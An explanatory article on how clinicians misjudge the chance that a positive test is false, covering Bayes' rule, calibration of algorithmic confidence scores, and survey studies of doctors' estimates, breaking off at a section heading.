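# How clinicians judge false-positive risk, and what showing them calibrated confidence scores does

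## What a false positive is and what a confidence score states

A false positive is a test result that indicates a disease in a person who does not have it. Almost every medical test produces some, and so do the algorithms that analyze scans or monitor hospital records for signs of illness. Before ordering a biopsy or starting treatment, a clinician with a positive result needs to judge how likely it is to be wrong. Researchers have asked doctors versions of this question since 1978, and doctors usually give far too low an estimate. For algorithms, a common proposal is to display a confidence score beside each output, a number for how likely the output is to be right. Research on the error and the proposed remedy uses a few quantities whose similar names are easy to confuse.

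### From a test's accuracy to the chance that a result is wrong

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of the people tested who have the disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the disease who test positive, which equals one minus specificity.

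Sensitivity and the false-positive rate both start from people whose true condition someone has already established. The clinician is in the opposite position, with a result in hand and the condition unknown. What she needs is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are right, or its complement, the false-positive risk, which is the chance that a given positive result is wrong. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, leads from the test's properties to the PPV:

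PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of everyone tested who have the disease and test positive. The denominator adds the share who test positive without having it.

The rule is easier to follow in counts. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a mammogram with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 9%, in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. The first column below follows that example for 1,000 people. The second applies the same test to a group in which 20% have the disease, as might happen in a clinic that sees only patients with a suspicious symptom.

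| | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 10 | 200 |
| People with the disease whom the test flags | 9 | 180 |
| People without the disease | 990 | 800 |
| People without the disease whom the test flags | 89 | 72 |
| All positive results | 98 | 252 |
| False-positive rate | 9% | 9% |
| Positive predictive value | 9% | 71% |
| False-positive risk | 91% | 29% |

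The false-positive rate is 9% in both groups because the test is the same. The false-positive risk, which is the chance that a flag is wrong, is 91% in the first group and 29% in the second. A clinician who mistakes the 9% for this risk underestimates it by a factor of about ten in the first group and three in the second. In the first group, where prevalence is 1%, people without the disease outnumber people with it by 99 to 1, so false positives far outnumber true positives even though the test flags only 9% of people without the disease and nearly all of those with it.

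A second form of the rule separates the test's contribution from the population's. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, multiplies the odds before the evidence by a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result changes the odds. For a positive result, that factor is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 90 ÷ 9, or 10. Odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, a probability of 9%, and odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, or 71%. Base-rate neglect is the error of focusing on this factor and giving too little weight to prevalence, which determines the starting odds.

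Real tests can do worse than the invented ones. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) uses data from 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy. The test was PSA density, the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the gland. At the chosen cutoff, it flagged 489 of the 499 men with clinically significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%. It also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without such cancer, so 74% of the positive results were wrong. A positive result barely changed the probability of significant cancer, from 23% before the test to 26% after it. Negative results were more informative, since 96% of them were correct. Raising the cutoff from 0.08 to 0.15 lowers sensitivity to 72% and raises specificity to 57%. By Bayes' rule, the false-positive risk then falls only to about 67%, and the test misses more than a quarter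 of the significant cancers.

Even a test with high specificity can produce mostly false positives when the condition is rare. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, considers screening for mild cognitive impairment with a test of 95% specificity and 80% sensitivity. If 1% of 10,000 people have the condition, 575 test positive and 495 of them do not have it, a false-positive risk of 86%. He puts the prevalence among people over 60 at about 5%, at which the false-positive risk is 54%.

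The literature uses terms inconsistently, which can cause confusion. Colquhoun's 2014 paper calls the chance that a positive result is false the "false discovery rate" and, at one point, "our false positive rate". Three years later he settled on "false positive risk", because the term is nearly self-explanatory and statisticians already used "false discovery rate" in connection with multiple comparisons. His main subject was significance tests in experiments, but the arithmetic is the same for diagnostic tests. In *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, White and Algeri (2023) study a different quantity, the chance that a person who follows American screening guidelines gets at least one false positive in a lifetime. That chance grows with the number of tests a person takes and doesn't indicate whether any particular positive is wrong.

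The table holds sensitivity and the false-positive rate fixed while prevalence changes, a textbook simplification that is only roughly true. Patients in a specialist clinic may differ from people at a screening session in how advanced their disease is, and a test may work better on one group than on the other. Epidemiologists call this the spectrum effect, and because of it the calculation needs inputs that fit the patient. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* gives the example of an exercise test for coronary artery disease, whose positive likelihood ratio was 3.8 in people with high systolic blood pressure and 17.0 in people with lower pressure. For a patient with a 20% chance of disease beforehand, a positive result would raise the chance to 49% using the first ratio and 81% using the second.

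### The two meanings of a confidence score

Designers use "confidence score" to mean either the probability that the patient has the disease or the probability that the algorithm's output is correct. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 papers on interfaces for health professionals, classes an estimate of disease risk as an output of the algorithm and lists the system's confidence in that output separately. In machine learning, confidence usually means the probability of being correct, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it this way. The clinical system in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) also uses this meaning. Its score is a model's estimate of the probability that the diagnosis the software proposed for a hospital admission matches the principal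 diagnosis.

A confidence score can state the probability of disease or the probability that the software's answer is correct. When an algorithm that chooses between "disease" and "no disease" gives a positive result, these probabilities are the same. If the probability of pneumonia is 80% and the software flags pneumonia, the flag has an 80% chance of being right and the false-positive risk is 20%. The two probabilities can differ when the software clears the patient. A patient with a 20% probability of pneumonia might appear on one screen as "risk 20%" and on another as "no pneumonia, confidence 80%". A reader who mistakes one kind of score for the other would think this patient's probability of pneumonia is 80%.

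An algorithm can be working as intended when it flags a patient with a low confidence score. A hospital may set an alarm for a dangerous condition to go off at a 10% probability of disease, because missing a case is far worse than doing an unnecessary check. Nine in ten alarms with a score of 10% will then be false.

The gap between the meanings widens when there are several possible diagnoses. A confidence of 45% in the leading diagnosis leaves 55% for the others, and it matters a good deal whether most of that belongs to one lethal alternative or is spread over ten harmless ones. Many classifiers compute a probability for every diagnosis but report only the most probable one. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) criticises this convention for erasing clinically relevant uncertainty.

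### Calibration and how researchers measure it

Whichever meaning it has, a score should be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 80 of 100 outputs with a confidence of 80% should be correct, and about 10 of 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% should have the disease or develop it later.

Calibration is distinct from discrimination, which is an algorithm's ability to give higher scores to patients with the disease than to patients without it. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which another team had checked on 2 million patients. The models discriminated almost equally well, scoring 0.771 and 0.776 on the standard scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model that scored 0.771 was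 well calibrated, but the one that scored 0.776 overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, the calibrated model would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and the other model would have selected 206.

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Guo and colleagues compute it by sorting outputs into bands of confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps with each band weighted by its share of the cases. Here is an invented set of 200 outputs, with scores for the probability that the output is correct:

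| Confidence band | Outputs | Average score | Correct outputs | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55–70% | 100 | 60% | 70 | 70% | 10 points | 5.0 |
| 70–85% | 60 | 80% | 45 | 75% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 85–100% | 40 | 95% | 32 | 80% | 15 points | 3.0 |

The expected calibration error is the sum of the last column, 9.5 percentage points. Because it is an average, it does not show that the largest gap is in the top band, where clinicians have the most reason to follow the output. In that band, one output in five is wrong, while the scores imply one in twenty. The measure also ignores direction, so scores that are too low in the lowest band raise the error in the same way as scores that are too high in the top band.

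The result also depends on how many bands the analyst chooses, a weakness that *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) identifies in all measures of this type. If all 200 outputs go into a single band, the average score is 73%, the accuracy is 73.5%, and the error shrinks to half a percentage point, even though the algorithm has not changed. A low published error therefore means little without the number of bands and, preferably, the bands themselves.

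Developers can often repair calibration after training. The simplest method, histogram binning, replaces every score in a band with the accuracy observed there, so 95% in the table becomes 80%. The repaired scores will be well calibrated for new patients only if those patients resemble the ones in the sample. Overconfidence is common in neural networks but not universal, so some algorithms need less repair than others. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

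### Why a calibrated score can be useless

After the repair, the scores in the table are calibrated, but they run only from 70% to 80% and barely separate good outputs from bad ones. The extreme case is an algorithm that uses no information about the patient and always gives the prevalence. In the group of 1,000 with 20% prevalence, it would assign everyone a 20% probability of disease. Exactly 20% of them have the disease, so the calibration is perfect and the expected calibration error is zero, but the scores give a clinician no information about whom to treat.

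The constant score lacks sharpness, the extent to which scores separate people with different chances of disease. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) sets out how calibration and sharpness combine to determine a score's error. If disease counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the average squared difference between score and outcome equals the variance of the outcome, minus sharpness, plus miscalibration. With 20% prevalence, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The constant score has no miscalibration and no sharpness, so its error is also 0.16. Suppose instead that each of the 252 people flagged by the test in the first table gets a score of 71%, and each of the 748 it cleared, including the 20 cases it missed, gets 2.7%. These scores are also calibrated, but they are sharper, so their error is only 0.07.

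Selecting algorithms by calibration error alone can mislead. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a predictor that gives everyone the overall average does at least as well on the existing calibration measures as one that reports the true probability for each case. Truthful scores divide a sample into smaller groups, where chance alone produces gaps between scores and outcomes. A report of good calibration therefore also needs a measure of discrimination or sharpness.

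A calibrated 20% describes the group of patients who receive that score. It may not be the best available estimate for a particular patient, who may have features that the algorithm ignores. Van Calster and colleagues call calibration "strong" only when the predicted risk is correct for every combination of the patient characteristics in a model, and they consider this a utopian goal.

A calibrated probability of disease gives clinicians the result of the calculation they get wrong. For the flagged patients in the first table, it would be 9% at the lower prevalence and 71% at the higher. A clinician could subtract it from 100% to find the false-positive risk, without knowing the prevalence or applying Bayes' rule. Showing her the score might therefore prevent this error, provided that the score is calibrated for her patients, she reads it as the probability of disease, and she gives it due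 weight in her decision.

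## Test problems put to doctors since 1978

Researchers have usually tested whether doctors can work out a positive predictive value by giving them the prevalence of a disease and the accuracy of a test, then asking how likely a patient who tests positive is to have the disease. The doctors see no patient, and the problem supplies nearly every figure they need, so a wrong answer reflects trouble with the inference more than a gap in medical knowledge.

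### The Harvard question

In *Interpretation by physicians of clinical laboratory results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) gave faculty, staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School a problem about a diagnostic test. Cosmides and Tooby (1996), who later gave the problem to undergraduates, reproduce its wording. The test is meant "to detect a disease whose prevalence is 1/1000" and has "a false positive rate of 5%". Respondents had to estimate, as a percentage, how likely someone who tested positive was to be ill, without any information about that patient's symptoms or examination.

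Of 1,000 people, one has the disease, and we assume the test catches that case. Of the 999 others, 5% test positive, which is about 50 people. That makes 51 positive results, of which one, or about 2%, is correct. The false-positive risk is therefore about 98%.

Only 18% of the Harvard group answered 2%. The most common answer, given by 45%, was 95%. A doctor who gives that answer believes a positive result has a 5% chance of being wrong, about a twentieth of the true risk. Casscells and colleagues published figures for only these two answers, so the other 37% of answers are unknown.

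In 2014 another Harvard team, Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues, asked the same question in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*. Of 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students at a single hospital, 14 (23%) got it right. According to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, 2 of 10 students and 6 of 25 attending physicians answered correctly, which leaves 6 correct answers among the other 26 staff. The most common answer was again 95%. The sample is too small for the rise from 18% to 23% to be evidence of improvement.

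### Mammograms and Disease K

Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, examined the decision whether to biopsy a breast mass that might be malignant. He asked about a patient whose risk of cancer was 1% before a positive mammogram. The test had a sensitivity of 79.2% and a specificity of 90.4%. Among 10,000 such women, 100 have cancer and 79 of those test positive, while about 950 of the 9,900 without cancer also test positive. The chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer (the PPV) is therefore 79 ÷ 1,029, or 7.7%. Galloway (2011) recounts in *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* that about 95% of the physicians estimated it at around 75%, almost ten times too high.

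This is probably the best-known result in the field, though Eddy described his respondents as an informal group of approximately 100 physicians. Later papers tend to make the survey sound more exact. *Explaining computation of predictive values* describes a study in which 95 out of 100 physicians put the PPV of screening mammography at 70–80%. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* also changes the case from a breast mass to routine screening, rounds the sensitivity to 80%, and gives 7.8% as the correct answer. The arithmetic still holds, but the precision of "95 out of 100" comes more from later retellings than from the original survey.

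Berwick, Fineberg and Weinstein (1981) used a larger and better documented sample in *When Doctors Meet Numbers*. They gave a multiple-choice questionnaire to 281 people, mostly around Boston: 36 medical students, 45 hospital trainees, 151 practising physicians and 49 academic physicians. One item described a city of one million people, 1,000 of whom had "Disease K". A test was positive in 95% of people with the disease and negative in 95% of people without it, so the correct answer is again about 2%.

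Overall, 32% of respondents chose the correct band, 1 to 3%. Academic physicians did far better than the rest, with 65% correct. Among practising physicians, 21% were correct, about the rate expected from guessing among five options, and 74% chose one of the three bands that began at 50% or higher.

Galloway's own study is an exception. He asked British pathologists about a case in which an experienced colleague put the chance of tumour A at 99% and tumour B at 1%. A stain then came back positive. The stain is positive in 80% of B tumours and negative in 90% of A tumours. The correct probability of tumour B is 7.5%, and the 43 consultants who responded gave a median answer of 10%. Trainees, other doctors and medical students had the same median.

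The consultants' answers varied widely around the median, however, from 0% to 100%. Most were below 30%, but a second cluster above 90% pulled the mean up to 29.7%. About a third of the consultants gave half the correct figure or less, so the errors went in both directions. Some respondents may also have come close to the right answer through faulty reasoning, because the stain's false-positive rate happens to be 10%.

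### What 24 studies found

Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015), in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, reviewed the research up to September 2013. They found 24 studies, 22 of which tested whether health professionals could combine prevalence with a test's accuracy. In the 13 studies that reported the share of participants who estimated correctly, it ranged from 0% to 61%. Only two studies found some evidence of successful Bayesian reasoning.

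After a positive result, most participants overestimated the probability of disease and so underestimated the false-positive risk. Fewer studies covered negative results, and their findings were mixed. In one, 56% of participants wrongly raised their estimate of the probability of disease after a negative result.

The participants knew definitions better than they could use them. In multiple-choice questions, 76% to 88% picked the correct definition of sensitivity and 80% to 88% that of specificity. Fewer understood the measures most directly relevant to interpreting a patient's result. In one study, 61% were correct on PPV, compared with 76% on sensitivity, and in another only 17% could define the positive likelihood ratio. Recognising a definition is also easier than producing one. In a study of 50 general practitioners, 13 said they understood sensitivity, specificity and PPV. When the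 researchers interviewed those 13, one could define PPV and none could define specificity.

Clinical experience did not clearly help. Two studies found no difference between students and qualified doctors, and in a third, newly qualified doctors were right more often than experienced ones (29% versus 15%). Research experience helped in two studies, which fits the high scores of Berwick's academic physicians.

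Whiting and colleagues did not formally grade the quality of the studies, because no accepted tool exists for research of this type. Seventeen of the 24 studies had no comparison group. In the studies that reported correct estimates, the share of participants who gave no answer ranged from under 1% to 40%. The reviewers did not pool the results because the designs differed too much, and the range from 0% to 61% partly reflects how hard each problem was.

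The choice of problems also affects the direction of the errors. Most of the examples combined a low starting probability with a test too inaccurate to settle the diagnosis. When the correct answer is 2%, an estimate can be at most 2 points too low but up to 98 points too high. Whiting and colleagues point to older psychological research in which people revised their beliefs too little on strong evidence and too much on weak evidence. The tendency to overestimate is therefore best established for positive results that are weak evidence of an uncommon disease. Much screening produces such results, but these studies don't show that doctors overrate every positive test.

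### Why the answers are too high

These studies use the method of heuristics-and-biases research, the psychology programme that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous. Researchers compare clinicians' judgements with what statistical decision theory, including Bayes' rule, prescribes (*Heuristics and biases*, 1999). Gigerenzer (1991) cites the Harvard study as an example of the programme's spread into medical diagnosis.

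The usual explanation for doctors' errors is base-rate neglect. In the extreme case, a doctor ignores prevalence entirely but handles the rest of the problem correctly, which amounts to treating disease and health as equally likely before the test. For the Harvard question, with 100 people in each group, this gives 100 true positives and 5 false positives, so the doctor would put the chance of disease after a positive test at 95.2%.

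Kahneman and Tversky attributed much base-rate neglect to representativeness, the habit of judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. In a 1973 experiment, they had people read a personality sketch of a graduate student, "Tom W.", and judge which field he was probably studying. People judged by how well he fit each field's stereotype and ignored how many students each field had. A doctor who reasons this way about a mammogram would notice that a positive result is typical of cancer and estimate a high probability of cancer, perhaps close to the test's sensitivity.

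The Harvard question gives little opportunity for this habit, because it names no disease and describes no patient. Cosmides and Tooby say that representativeness cannot explain why respondents neglected prevalence in that question, and cite Tversky and Kahneman's own discussion of the problem in support.

Another explanation is that doctors confuse the chance of a positive result given disease with the chance of disease given a positive result. A doctor who does this will report the sensitivity as the PPV. In the Harvard question, a doctor who likewise mistakes the 5% false-positive rate for the false-positive risk will subtract it from 100% and answer 95%.

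These explanations predict different numbers for at least some problems. The table compares the predictions with the answers people gave. Cosmides and Tooby wrote the problem in the second row, a variant of the Harvard question, to distinguish between two of the explanations.

| Problem | Correct answer | Prevalence ignored, even odds assumed | Sensitivity reported as PPV | False-positive rate subtracted from 100% | Typical answer |
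|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard question, false-positive rate 5% | 2% | 95.2% | not stated | 95% | 95% |
| Same question, false-positive rate 40% | 0.25% | 71% | not stated | 60% | 60% |
| Eddy's mammogram | 7.7% | 89% | 79% | 90% | about 75% |
| Galloway's tumour stain | 7.5% | 89% | 80% | 90% | median 10%, second cluster above 90% |

The original Harvard question cannot distinguish someone who ignores prevalence from someone who misreads the false-positive rate, since both would say 95%. With a false-positive rate of 40%, the predictions separate. Cosmides and Tooby gave this variant to 25 Stanford students. Sixty percent of them answered 60%, and only one answered 71%. On the original wording, 56% of a similar group had answered 95%, so the same error seems to be at work in both versions. (A student who merely subtracted the only available percentage from 100 would give the same answer,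 with or without a theory of what it meant.)

Confusion of conditional probabilities could also explain Eddy's result. His physicians' answers were close to the test's sensitivity of 79% and well below the 89% they would have reached by ignoring prevalence but otherwise calculating correctly. Representativeness could produce much the same number, but Eddy also found the confusion in the medical literature, where writers treated true-positive and false-positive rates as predictive values. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* describes earlier work by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which clinicians often mistook sensitivity for PPV and gave the correct answer only 10% of the time.

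On balance, the data suggest that the very high answers come mainly from confusing conditional probabilities. Base-rate neglect is then largely a consequence, because someone who takes 5% to be the chance that the result is wrong has no reason to use the prevalence. *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training* treats the two as separate errors that together make overestimation more likely, and the test problems don't rule out a mixture.

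Some people made a different error. In the Stanford group that saw the original wording, 12% ignored the test result and answered 0.1%, which is the prevalence.

### Whether the wording is to blame

Critics of the Harvard question have pointed out that it never states the test's sensitivity, so it has no single exact answer. But no sensitivity would make 95% correct. A test that catches every case gives a PPV of 2%, and a less sensitive test gives a lower one. With a sensitivity of 50%, the PPV would be about 1%.

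The phrase "false positive rate" is a more serious problem. Berwick and colleagues asked their respondents to choose its definition, and the groups disagreed widely:

| Meaning chosen for "false-positive rate" | Medical students | Hospital trainees | Practising physicians | Academic physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people without the disease who test positive | 69% | 16% | 15% | 29% |
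| Share of positive results that are wrong | 0% | 60% | 26% | 49% |
| Share of everyone tested who get a false positive | 0% | 24% | 41% | 16% |
| Another answer, or none | 31% | 0% | 18% | 6% |

Berwick and colleagues preferred the meaning in the top row but acknowledged that some authorities used the one below it. If the phrase means the share of positive results that are wrong, the correct answer to the Harvard question is 95%, as Cosmides and Tooby stress. Practising physicians most often take it to mean the share of everyone tested who get a false positive. On that reading, 5% of 1,000 people is 50 false positives, against at most one true positive, so the answer is still 2%.

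Some of the 95% answers, then, probably came from doctors who had learned a different definition. To see how much this mattered, Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the question for another 25 students. The new version said that the test is positive in everyone with the disease and that "5% of all people who are perfectly healthy" also test positive. The share answering 95% fell from 56% to about 30%, and the share answering 2% rose from 12% to 36%. Clearer wording helped a good deal, but most of the students still got it wrong. (Their main claim was that people do much better when the figures appear as counts of people, which is a matter of format.)

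The participants in that experiment were undergraduates, so it can't show how many of the Harvard doctors misread the phrase. Evidence from doctors suggests that they make the error even when the wording is clearer. Morgan and colleagues (2021) gave practitioners a version that stated both sensitivity and specificity, and the median answer was still 95%. The Disease K item describes the test's performance in plain words, without the disputed phrase, yet practising physicians did no better than chance. None of Berwick's medical students defined the false-positive rate as the share of positive results that are wrong, but 67% still put the PPV for Disease K at 50% or more. Galloway also describes a study in which physicians supplied their own estimates of a mammogram's sensitivity and specificity and still overestimated the chance that a positive result meant cancer.

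Gerd Gigerenzer and David Murray suggested in 1987 that the Harvard doctors may have had good reason to reject the stated prevalence of 1 in 1,000. Clinicians mostly test people who already have symptoms, and for such patients that figure is far too low. The problem named no disease from which doctors could estimate a better figure, so they might reasonably have started from even odds and reached 95.2%. Cosmides and Tooby tested this idea by adding that a lottery had selected the people tested, which should have persuaded respondents to use the stated prevalence. The share of correct answers did not rise significantly. The 40% variant also counts against the idea, because someone who started from even odds would have answered 71%, and almost nobody did. This evidence also comes from students, who have less reason than doctors to distrust the stated prevalence.

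The objection to the samples is harder to answer. Manrai's team questioned 61 people in one hospital, and Eddy's sample was informal. Galloway's respondents were about 3% of British consultant pathologists, and only 52% of the consultants who took his survey attempted the question. Berwick and colleagues chose sites where they had contacts and departments were willing to cooperate. They considered their results more useful for comparing groups than for measuring doctors' absolute ability. The percentages in these studies are therefore poor estimates of how many doctors in general would make the error. The evidence that the error is common is much stronger, because studies found it in different decades and with different problems and wordings.

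None of these researchers checked whether doctors who answered wrongly made worse decisions in practice, and Berwick and colleagues did not claim that they would. Among the practising physicians in their study, those who had graduated longer ago scored lower on the full questionnaire. One explanation the researchers offered was that experienced clinicians let these skills lapse because good practice doesn't depend on them.

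## Surveys using realistic patient cases

With a real patient, a doctor has to judge from age, symptoms and history how likely the disease is before any test. In Bayes' rule, this estimate, called the pretest probability, replaces the prevalence figure that a test problem would supply. Surveys built around short patient cases ask doctors to make this estimate, so they can show whether doctors go wrong before the test, in reading the result, or both.

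### Four cases from primary care

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed primary care practitioners in seven American states and the District of Columbia. Of the 723 people offered a paper questionnaire, 553 completed it. They included 290 residents (doctors still in specialist training), 202 attending physicians, and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants.

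The survey described four patients:

- a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a productive cough, worsening breathlessness and reduced breath sounds on one side, who might have pneumonia
- a 45-year-old woman at an annual visit, with no symptoms of breast cancer and no specific risk factors for it
- a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, a normal electrocardiogram and no risk factors, who might have cardiac ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle
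- a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating, who might have a urinary tract infection

For each patient, respondents estimated the probability of disease before the test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians set the correct ranges from systematic reviews and other published research. The table shows the median estimate, followed by the panel's range in brackets.

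| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Would treat after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) | 99.6% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) | not reported |
| Cardiac ischemia, exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) | 78% |
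| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) | 71% |

Every median estimate of the probability of disease is above the panel's range. The median practitioner put the false-positive risk of the mammogram at 50%, but the evidence-based range is 91% to 97%. For the stress test, the median was 30% and the evidence-based range is 89% to 98%. Morgan and colleagues describe the overestimates as two- to tenfold, but some were larger. The 5% estimate for the pretest probability of breast cancer is more than 16 times the highest defensible value. Residents, attending physicians and the other practitioners all overestimated, and the differences between the groups were small compared with their errors.

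Most respondents would have treated the woman with chest pain for ischemia and given the man antibiotics, although after a positive test each patient had at most an 11% chance of having the disease being treated. After a negative chest X-ray, 72.5% would still have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia.

The urine case is the least reliable of the four because part of the disagreement may be about definitions. The man's case describes asymptomatic bacteriuria, bacteria in the urine without symptoms of infection, which is now considered a separate condition. A practitioner who still counts it as an infection would take a positive culture as near proof of one.

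### Starting too high and moving too far

A practitioner's estimate of 70% after a positive stress test could be too high because the estimate before the test was too high, because the practitioner overrated the test, or both. To separate these errors, Morgan and colleagues calculated an imputed likelihood ratio for each practitioner, which is the odds the practitioner gave after the test divided by the odds they gave before it. This ratio measures how much weight the practitioner gave the result, knowingly or not.

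For the stress test, for example, the median estimate of the chance of ischemia was 10% before the test (odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11) and 70% after a positive result (odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33). Dividing the second odds by the first gives 21, so a practitioner with these estimates treated a positive result as multiplying the odds of ischemia by 21. According to the evidence, a positive result multiplies them by 2.0 to 2.7.

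For this test, most of the error comes from giving the result too much weight, not from starting with too high a probability. Someone who started at 10% and weighted the result correctly would end at 23% at most. Someone who started at 4.4%, the top of the evidence range, and then multiplied the odds by 21 would end at 49%. The correct answer is no higher than 11%.

The other tests gave a different picture:

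| Test | Median ratio, positive result | Evidence | Median ratio, negative result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 4.8 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mammogram | 44.3 | 13–33 | 1.0 | 0.05–0.24 |
| Exercise stress test | 21.0 | 2.0–2.7 | 0.6 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Urine culture | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For urine culture, the median likelihood ratios match the evidence for both positive and negative results. For the chest X-ray, the median positive ratio is nearly twice what it should be, but this has little effect on the final estimate. A practitioner who put the chance of pneumonia at 80% before the X-ray and weighed a positive result correctly would reach 91%, close to the median of 95%. Nearly all of the error in the pneumonia case came from the estimate made before the X-ray.

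Mammography is harder to classify because whether practitioners overreact to a positive result depends on how their answers are summarized. The median estimate rose from 5% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 19 and is within the evidence range. The published figure of 44.3 is larger because it is the median of the practitioners' individual ratios. After a negative mammogram, practitioners clearly adjusted their estimates too little. A ratio of 1.0 means no change, and at least a quarter of the residents gave a higher probability of cancer after the negative result than before it.

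Small differences near the ends of the scale also change the ratios sharply. Moving from 90% to 99% gives a ratio of 11, while moving from 90% to 100% gives 111, because the researchers entered 100% as 99.9% to make the division possible. The median ratio for urine culture was accurate overall, but it was 5.1 for residents, 16.9 for attending physicians and 27 for the other practitioners. Morgan and colleagues add that the apparent accuracy for pneumonia and urinary infection may be an artefact, because estimates that start high have little room to rise. The finding that practitioners start with inflated estimates is firmer, because it held in all four cases, while the error in reading the result varied by test.

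The same questionnaire included the Harvard question, reworded to state a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The median answer was the familiar 95%, and at least half of the residents gave exactly that figure. Their median estimate of the chance of disease after a negative result was 5%, but the correct answer is zero because a test with 100% sensitivity misses no one who has the disease.

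This question is similar in structure to the mammogram case. The invented disease has a prevalence of 0.1%, and a positive result multiplies the odds by 20. The 45-year-old woman has a 0.2% to 0.3% probability of breast cancer, and a positive mammogram multiplies the odds by 13 to 33. Yet the median answer was 95% for the invented disease and 50% for breast cancer. Practitioners were still far off about the mammogram, but they did better on this familiar test, without accuracy figures, than on the abstract question that gave them all the figures they needed.

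### Six cases in Istanbul

In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) adapted the American cases for Turkey. They interviewed 414 family physicians in five districts of Istanbul, about two-thirds of those working there. Three cases involved cancer screening in people without symptoms, and three involved patients with symptoms of an infection. The next table again shows the evidence in brackets. Its last two columns apply the odds calculation to the published medians, which is rougher than computing a ratio for each physician.

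| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | Factor implied by the medians | Factor implied by the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 10% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (2.5–8.7%) | 9 | 13–32 |
| Cervical cancer, Pap smear | 5% (0.01%) | 50% (0.14%) | 19 | 14 |
| Colorectal cancer, stool blood test | 5% (0.06%) | 40% (0.74%) | 13 | 12 |
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 20% (5%) | 85% (6.2%) | 23 | 1.3 |
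| Urinary tract infection, urinalysis | 40% (0–1%) | 90% (0–8.3%) | 14 | 9 |
| COVID-19, PCR test | 80% (45–56%) | 99% (95.4%) | 25 | 16–25 |

For the Pap smear and the stool test, the physicians' median estimates started far from the correct values but changed by roughly the right factor. Their median pretest probability of cervical cancer was 500 times the evidence-based value of 0.01%. If they had started at 0.01% and multiplied the odds by the same factor of 19, they would have ended at about 0.2%, very close to the correct value. In all three cancer cases, the median was the same after a negative result as before the test, matching the American finding for mammograms.

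The physicians appear to overreact strongly to the chest X-ray, but the reference values for it are somewhat doubtful. They imply that a positive X-ray barely changes the odds of pneumonia, whereas the American panel estimated that it multiplies them by 2.6. Ataç and colleagues' reference value for the chance of COVID-19 after a negative PCR test, 0.04%, is also hard to believe, because it would mean that the test misses fewer than one infection in a thousand. The physicians' median of 50% was probably too high, but by less than the comparison suggests.

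The estimate after a positive PCR test was the most accurate in the survey, which the researchers credit to up-to-date guidance from the health ministry. It looks less accurate when expressed as a false-positive risk, because the physicians' estimate was 1% and the correct figure was 4.6%. On the abstract control question, the Istanbul medians were 95% and 5%, the same as in the United States.

### Whether doctors take the patient into account

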